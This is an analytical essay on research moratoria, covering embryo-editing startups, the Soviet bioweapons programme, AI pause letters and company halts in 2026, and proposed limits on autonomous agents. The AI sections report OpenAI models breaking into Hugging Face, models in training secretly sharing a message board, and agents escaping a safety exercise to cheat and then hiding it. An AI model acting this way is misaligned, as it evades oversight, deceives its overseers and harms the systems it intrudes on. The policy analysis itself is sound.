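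Manhattan Genomics was the first company to announce that it would try to edit embryos to create babies, according to NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025). The company lasted about four months. Its founders, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli, fell out over a related company in the Cayman Islands, and Tie says she returned the investors' money.

In March 2026, Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, which promised to operate only in the United States and to do only research. In September, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was testing its gene-repair technology in cells.

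Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised almost $30 million. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, describes this as the largest known investment in the technology. Preventive's backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Katherine Long said on KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Preventive's executives had privately claimed to have found a couple interested in taking part. The company's founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said Preventive would first establish that the technique was safe.

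| Entrant | Start | Outcome by late 2026 | Children known |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | Recruited couples from 2017 | Three years in prison | Three |
| Denis Rebrikov | Announced plans in June 2019 | Health ministry called the work premature | None |
| Bootstrap Bio | About the end of 2023 | Ran out of money in late 2025 | None |
| Preventive | About May or June 2025 | Still researching safety, with almost $30 million raised | None |
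| Manhattan Genomics | Announced in August 2025 | Closed after about four months | None |
| Origin Genomics | March 2026 | Testing in cells | None |

There are enough companies to suggest a rush into the field, but more than eleven years after the 2015 appeals, only one scientist is known to have produced edited children, and he did so before any of these companies existed. Another attempt could have gone unnoticed, since He Jiankui kept his experiment secret until after the twins were born and a family might want privacy. A company that hopes to sell embryo editing to the public would find it harder to hide an attempt.

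The halts only partly explain the lack of births. CRISPR often edits some cells of an embryo and misses others, or edits them differently, which leaves a mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot be sure what the rest contain. Even without a moratorium, careful scientists would have waited for a solution to this problem.

Less careful people might not have waited. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, suggested implanting edited embryos abroad. Undark reports that he thought a well-funded team could probably do it in 12 to 24 months. If he is right, the project mainly lacks money and people willing to go ahead, and stigma and legal bans make both harder to find.

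### Why the companies appeared in 2025

Companies appeared about a decade after 2015, the year of the first appeals and of the budget rider that blocks American trials. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had spent six years in the field, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing the technology towards the clinic until several companies did so in 2025. If prohibitions attracted companies, some should have appeared soon after 2015. A prohibition that stayed the same for ten years cannot by itself explain why several appeared so suddenly.

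The May 2025 call does not explain the new entrants any better. Bootstrap Bio was already well over a year old by then, and Harrington had discussed the low potential cost of embryo editing in a 2024 blog post. The societies were partly reacting to the companies. They repeated their appeal in November 2025 because of news about commercial efforts, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Calls and new entrants can therefore coincide even if the calls attract nobody.

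The founders and their backers gave other reasons. Harrington told NPR that the tools had "dramatically changed" over the past decade. Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, can rewrite DNA without cutting both strands, which leaves fewer ways for the repair to go wrong. In one recent study of prime editing in ordinary body cells, unintended insertions and deletions occurred in fewer than one in 500 edits.

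Armstrong said the time was right for a leading American company in the field, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley’s race to produce genetically engineered humans*. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School cited politics, since some people around President Trump wanted to raise birth rates and were interested in reproductive technology. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, saw people who wanted to improve their children coming together with people comfortable with new technology and people with the money and daring to try.

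None of the founders described the calls for a halt as an opportunity. Harrington came closest when he complained that people had avoided the subject because it was too controversial. That suggests he saw the taboo as a mistake to correct, but it doesn't show that he entered because more cautious scientists had stayed out. Founders would have little reason to admit such a motive.

The founders' actions are more informative, as they seem to have treated the prohibition as an obstacle that affected where they might work. Bootstrap Bio considered Honduras and Preventive considered the United Arab Emirates because American law blocked their work. Manhattan Genomics wanted the rider revised, which it would be unlikely to want if it expected to profit from the exclusion of its rivals.

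Tie promised to stay in the United States but planned to get round federal law. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that she hoped to use state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments.

### Who pays when public money is absent

The selection argument works better as an explanation of who funds the research. The federal government does not pay for research on human embryos. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University, told NPR in 2025 that money from technology investors would therefore be welcome. She wants researchers to establish safety first and to focus initially on preventing disease. She started advising Preventive in October 2025.

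In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing on human embryos not intended for pregnancy. The edits caused much less chromosome damage than earlier attempts. The New York Times (2026) reported that Nucleus Genomics would support the next stage of the work. The company sells embryo screening for $9,999 and offers predictions of traits such as IQ and eye colour. It also hopes to sell editing eventually, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

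The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, warns that money for embryo editing increasingly comes from people openly interested in "optimization", which can mean taller or more intelligent children as well as healthier ones. The lack of federal money left scientists more dependent on these funders, though it did not create the funders' interest in optimization. A public agency could have paid for the same experiments and insisted on different priorities.

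A simpler explanation for why firms focused on disease have stayed away is that they would have very few customers. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would almost certainly pass the disease to every embryo. If a dozen couples each had ten embryos edited at $5,000 per embryo, a price start-ups have suggested, the market would be worth $600,000 a year.

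Demand for heritable editing to prevent disease would be larger in sub-Saharan Africa, where thousands of couples may be certain to pass on the mutations that cause sickle cell disease, but few of them could pay for IVF. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that heritable editing was useful only for enhancement. So a company that wants a large market has a reason to go beyond preventing disease, whether or not a moratorium has driven away its cautious rivals.

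### How much the moratorium restrained

The Columbia experiment reopened the argument about whether moratoria work. In *Human Possibilities*, the blogger ctrlalthuman (2026) argues that a moratorium binds only people who are already careful, and reports that the head of one of the three societies thought the experiment went against their call. Futurism's *Designer Embryos* reports that Alexis Komor, a scientist who helped develop base editing, suggested that Egli's team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement".

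The team does not appear to have broken any agreement. Scientists had been editing embryos in the laboratory since 2015, with the encouragement of that year's summit, and KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* describes a group at the University of Cambridge that was also using base editing. The more widely accepted limit is on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Egli said his work was nowhere near ready for a clinic. But better laboratory methods make it easier for someone else to cross that limit. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, responded by again calling for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing.

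Anyone who wants to edit embryos despite the prohibitions faces obstacles created by the halts and the stigma. Will Harborne of the investment firm LongGame Ventures said ethical concerns made his firm unwilling to invest in embryo editing in the near future. Hysolli thought uncertainty about regulation could discourage investors. The Broad Institute, which licenses base and prime editing, prohibits licensees from using its CRISPR technologies to modify the human germline. Non-profit laboratories do not need a written licence for internal research, so this restriction mainly affects companies.

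Tie told the *Guardian* that there was "no way to stop this" (Kleeman, 2026). Fyodor Urnov, a Berkeley geneticist who strongly opposes the companies, also says nobody can stop them. Yet Bootstrap Bio stopped because investors wouldn't give it more money, and Preventive's $30 million is one-hundredth of what California committed to stem cell research when federal support was limited. So far the entrants have been few, poorly funded by the standards of biotechnology, and slow to reach patients.

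### Countries that saw an opening

Governments are better placed than start-ups to benefit from another country's halt, because they can fund research for years and change their own laws. The clearest testimony comes from a doctoral thesis by Dominique McMahon, quoted by Vakili and colleagues. McMahon interviewed people in China, India and Brazil about regenerative medicine, which tries to repair or replace damaged tissue. Several interviewees in each country said the field was strategic to enter because some countries, particularly the United States, were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cell research. They thought these political struggles gave them a real chance to make a difference.

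Here, unlike in embryo editing, people said that a restriction was one reason they entered the field. In the formula for relative pace, any research that began for this reason counts towards e, the new activity that a halt draws in. But interviews show only what people remember or want to emphasise, and a national strategy does not always lead to much research.

The publication figures give the claim mixed support. China produced 6 per cent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, but 11 per cent of papers on other stem cells and 13 per cent of those on RNA interference. India produced 2 per cent of the embryonic papers and 1 per cent in each comparison field. Brazil was not among the 16 leading countries. Levine found China above its usual share in earlier years, so Chinese scientists may have entered the field early and then expanded faster in others. Israel, Singapore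 and South Korea specialised in embryonic stem cells much more clearly, though nobody in McMahon's study represented them.

The American policy withheld American money but placed no obligation on laboratories in Beijing or São Paulo, so the interviewees' countries were also not defying anyone. Restrictions in one country do not necessarily favour careless research elsewhere. Britain gained ground in embryonic stem cell research while requiring a licence for every project that used human embryos.

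### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. The convention, which prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and was one of three governments responsible for administering its membership. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to expand their biological weapons programme. By 1974 they had established Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

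The Soviet Union was not a new entrant, since its biological weapons programme went back to the 1920s, and historians do not generally explain the programme's expansion as an attempt to exploit the treaty. The timing alone seems to strongly support the argument about new entrants, because the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, the treaty would bind other countries, and a government that cheated would have almost no competitors.

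Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history of the Soviet biological weapons programme emphasises the role of ambitious scientists. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, had wrecked Soviet genetics, and by 1970 the country was far behind in molecular biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, helped persuade military and political leaders that the new biology could produce better weapons, and the field received larger budgets as a result.

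Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later emigrated to America, wrote that he had assumed the United States had a secret programme until he toured former weapons sites there in 1991. American intelligence may have helped create this belief by feeding Moscow false information about secret weapons work, but historians are unsure how much influence that had.

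A government that expects its rival to cheat fears falling behind, and would fear this even without a treaty. That motive differs from seeing an opportunity in a field its rival has abandoned. The convention did contribute by making cheating fairly safe, since it provided for no routine inspections. The evidence therefore suggests that the ban failed to stop a programme whose supporters already had reasons to pursue it, but does not establish that the ban attracted them. Some leader may still have seen the American withdrawal as an opportunity, but historians cannot check because Russia's military archives remain closed.

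### The rush before a ban

A ban can also speed up work before it takes effect. A laboratory that expects to lose permission in December has a reason to finish its experiments in November. Law-abiding researchers may therefore do the work earlier, even if no reckless newcomers enter the field. If they would otherwise have worked more slowly or never run the experiments, the expected ban may lead to a result that the ban cannot undo once it takes effect.

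In August 1958 the United States and Britain offered to suspend their nuclear tests from the end of October. The United States then carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before its suspension began, and the Soviet Union also tested repeatedly that October.

Biotechnology does not appear to offer a documented case of people rushing to finish work before a ban took effect. The Berg letter set no future start date for scientists to beat. The two bird flu teams had finished their disputed experiments before the pause, but they had planned the work long before anyone proposed one. The embryo-editing companies hoped for looser American rules in 2025, so they had no deadline to beat.

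The closest thing to a measurement of how scientists respond to an expected restriction suggests that they slow down rather than rush. Furman and colleagues attributed the early drop in American stem cell research to political uncertainty. That explanation is doubtful, but scientists may well hesitate to start a long project if they expect to lose their funding halfway through. A weapons laboratory with devices ready to test can hurry before a restriction more easily than a biologist who needs months to establish a cell line.

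Governments can also prevent a rush by choosing a cut-off date that has already passed or is about to. Bush announced his stem cell policy in a televised speech at 9 p.m. and made that same hour the cut-off, so nobody had time to create extra stem cell lines that would qualify.

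## Calls to pause AI since 2023 and what followed them

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the best-known call to halt AI, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. If the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause that outsiders could verify, it called on governments to impose one. The letter left laboratories no time to rush work through before the pause, because it asked them to stop immediately, but none of them stopped.

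More than 30,000 people eventually signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Few of them trained large AI systems, so most could not start the pause by stopping their own work, as the biologists behind the Berg letter could.

In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He was correcting a claim in an earlier draft of the letter, not agreeing to a pause, though outsiders would have had difficulty telling the difference. Meanwhile, Google was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4.

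Musk incorporated an AI company, xAI, on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced the company in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. The letter can't have given him the idea, and since no rival stopped, it didn't give him time to catch up either. But his signature made it easier to dismiss the letter as a latecomer's attempt to hold back the leaders.

Investment in AI rose steeply after the letter, but this is weak evidence that the letter attracted it. Before the letter, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the company in January 2023.

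### Did warnings create the leading laboratories?

A more serious charge is that earlier warnings about AI helped create the companies now building it, and some of the founders have said so. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, had probably done more than anyone to accelerate the technology. He said Yudkowsky had helped the London laboratory DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

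In a May 2015 email that became public in a later lawsuit, Altman told Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December.

Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, and that his belief that careful builders could reduce them led to the company. Donors and investors worried about those risks also funded both companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who credits Yudkowsky with alerting him to the danger, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million.

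These statements are good evidence that warnings influenced who built advanced AI. The email is the strongest, because Altman wrote it privately before there was a company to promote. His tweet is weaker, since he was teasing a critic. Founders also benefit from saying they entered the field out of concern for humanity.

It is harder to establish whether the field moved faster as a result. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind almost all later language models. Many of the people who joined OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably have done similar work elsewhere. But Google hurried its own products in response to ChatGPT, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety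 causes others to race towards superintelligence as well.

The warnings probably drew in some new activity (e in the formula for relative pace), but nobody can say how much. Most of them did not call for a halt, and the founders who took them seriously had concluded that a halt was impossible. As in the al-Qaeda case, this account omits everyone who heard the same warnings and founded nothing, including those who went into safety research instead.

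### From outsiders to employees

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories included Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. These conditions make the proposal a moratorium, but like India's condition for Bt brinjal, they don't specify how to judge whether the public is satisfied. No leading laboratory stopped work in response.

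In 2026 people inside AI companies began to discuss slowing down. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes this as a call for laboratories to slow or temporarily pause, which seems to overstate Anthropic's position. The article also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before publishing *When AI Builds Itself*.

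The following month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, while competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

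OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying the world might one day need to pace AI. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that countries and companies must prepare in advance, because by the time they need to slow down, it will be too late to arrange a slowdown well.

The employees asked for less than the outsiders had in 2023. They had more leverage because they knew how the systems worked and their employers depended on them, but none of them promised in the letter to stop any of their own work.

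In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He still opposes a full stop, which he considers "infeasible and undesirable".

### What the companies stopped

Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain dangerous capabilities, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI was the first of the two companies to announce an actual halt.

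During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had for months been able to use what amounted to a shared message board. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own safety rules required it to slow development until it had better safeguards.

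OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists what stopped:

- Straight after the break-in, OpenAI paused its research clusters' use of frontier models in any run that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly.
- It paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
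- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it did smaller ones. It gave no end date.

Many of Astra's other workloads had yet to move to more secure systems on 18 August. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The monitoring continues after the pauses end, so, like the select agent rules, it makes research more expensive without stopping it.

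The delay to Astra was fairly short. By October 2026, Chandra and colleagues were publishing results from GPT-6 Astra on physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*. OpenAI attributed its halt to the break-in and the Astra tests, and did not mention any open letter. The letter may have made a pause easier to announce, but an accident and a rule the company had already written seem to have mattered more. Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

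Government action also kept some models from customers. A dispute over how US export controls applied to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, led to a suspension of Anthropic models in mid-2026. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. These halts affected the supply of models more than the research behind them. If they had lasted for years, they might have reduced research by cutting the companies' income, as the European moratorium did for crops, but they were much shorter.

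On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

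Amodei also promised an experiment in which, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that all this came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would now move to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the announcement if it were a cover for racing ahead. Biologists relied on the same informal check in 1974. It might expose an outright lie, but a pause that happens to fit the company's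 schedule is much harder to expose.

### Why six weeks may amount to three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the project thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

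Amodei's six weeks refers to a delay in starting one training run. The forecasters estimated the delay in reaching a capability, assuming that Anthropic's research continues while the run is on hold.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier forecasting models that multiply the computing power used for training by software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from each unit of that power. In both models, research improves software efficiency, and research speeds up with more computing power for experiments and more AI systems to do the work. Postponing a pretraining run leaves researchers with their experiments and current models, and they may even be able to borrow the chips that the run would have used.

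The postponed training run also benefits from whatever researchers discover in the meantime. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, six weeks of research lets the same chips do the work of about 23 per cent more chips (6 to the power of 6/52 is 1.23), so the January run should produce a better model than the November run would have.

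Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers if it had arrived six weeks earlier. Losing two or three days in six weeks is equivalent to working at 93 to 95 per cent of the normal pace.

Other evidence suggests that research matters more than the date of any one training run. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in two well-known models and found that even strict limits on computing power would have allowed about half of them.

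A waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days has a larger effect because it restricts research itself, and does so with each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
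| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
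| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

Even these delays are modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't confirm either. Lifland wants a full pause and so has a motive to find partial measures inadequate, though he also says the 14-day wait would do more than the six-week delay. Nobody has tested the model against a real pause, because there has hardly been one.

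The six weeks may still have been worth it for Anthropic's stated purpose. If the aim is to secure the weights before a more dangerous model exists, the security team gets all six weeks to prepare, even if the rest of the field is delayed by only three days.

### The main objections

Amodei objects to a full stop because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the research lead matters less than the American advantage in computing power, which is about nine to one, because more chips mean more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in the economy. Parrack considers several ways this argument could fail, such as China pooling its chips when the United States cannot, or American export controls breaking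 down.

A slowdown in the United States might also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official who considered copying the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A short American pause would shorten the US lead only slightly if the official is right, but by up to a month for each month of pause if Chinese developers can advance on their own.

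Lifland accepts that the American lead is too short for the delay he wants. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he would pause research now and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Others fear that AI progress might not recover from a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that rapid progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive after a pause, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The history of genetically modified crops in Europe gives some support to the fear of a lasting slowdown, since applied research there did not recover after approvals resumed. But European shoppers did not want the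 crops, whereas more than a billion people already use AI. A pause of a few months would probably not end that demand, though a ten-year pause might well drive investors away.

Critics on the other side say the companies are offering far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait.

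A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. In the commenter's example, things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic reaches advanced AI quickly but only 60 per cent if a rival does, so the odds get worse if Anthropic stops and its rivals do not. The logic is sound if the numbers are right, but each company can believe that it is the careful one. Altman reasoned in much the same way about Google in 2015, which led to another competitor, OpenAI.

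Some critics also suspect that companies' warnings are a form of advertising, since calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Anthropic's critics point to its share sale. But Axios reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, which suggests they didn't think the warnings were good for business. Another investor found the warnings credible.

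### A request to pause research on codes

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and state secrets. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

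On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* but did not announce a pause. They said that they had restricted access to the findings, that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure, but says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others find the same weaknesses while the companies are paused, the people who maintain encryption will learn of them later than they otherwise would, but attackers may not be delayed.

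Her argument is stronger for cryptography than for most dangerous biology, because users can replace a code once they know it is weak, but nobody can replace the human immune system. The case for the NSA's request is that replacing a code takes years, while a published attack works immediately. If rival models are only months behind, a pause could give users those months to switch to safer codes, provided the government told the right people what to fix. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it might prefer to keep some weaknesses secret.

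### Agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Companies that want to pause together face a legal problem that biologists did not have in 1974. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, because such agreements usually leave customers with higher prices or worse products. Companies may each decide independently to slow down, even at the same time, but an agreement between them to do so can be unlawful.

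On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

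To prove coordination, the subscribers would have to show more than similar speeches. The leading companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn, and their two announced halts came three months apart, for different reasons and at different stages of training. This does not look much like a coordinated slowdown. But even a failed lawsuit can discourage companies, since lawyers may advise executives not to discuss the subject with rivals at all.

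The risk affects how companies might design a pause. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories individually promise not to pass common limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He proposed basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures in reply. But he pointed out that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

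Separate promises are legally safer than a joint one, although promises that refer to the same published limits could still help a plaintiff's case. A government order would avoid the problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether AI companies should get a formal exemption. Most opposed one, but they welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

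## Proposed limits on highly autonomous AI agents, tested against the record

An AI agent uses a language model to choose and carry out the steps towards a goal, and a highly autonomous agent does so with little or no human approval. Such agents became a political issue in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped a safety exercise to look for answers to their assignment, and had tried to hide their cheating. Members of Congress introduced the first of several bills two days after the disclosure.

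### Five levels of control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program only displays its output | Everything |
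| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it performs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

At the first four levels, developers choose the code that the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent writes its own code and may get round the block in a way that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to stop short of that level and keep some human control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

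They reached this position by reviewing research, industry surveys and product marketing to see how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. Some benefits grew with autonomy, but so did many risks, partly because an early mistake can spread through every later step. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy.

That last finding is hard to accept, because an agent that can write code can solve problems its developers gave it no tools for. The review also sorts risks without measuring them, so it cannot show that the fifth level is much more dangerous than the fourth. An agent that writes code on an isolated computer may well be safer than a simpler agent with access to a bank account.

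The fifth level is also hard to define. Ordinary coding assistants write and run new code, which would make them fully autonomous according to the table. Elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude these assistants. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. A ban on fully autonomous agents could therefore cover many existing products or none.

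### Autonomy as a setting

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, classifies agents by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plans and can pause it, but may have no way to take control. At the two highest levels, the user is only an approver or an observer.

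The essay treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent that has the same model and tools at every level of autonomy and is always asked for a report on how Americans use generative AI. When the user acts as operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. When the user acts as consultant, the agent drafts the plan, reads the literature and asks which areas to explore further.

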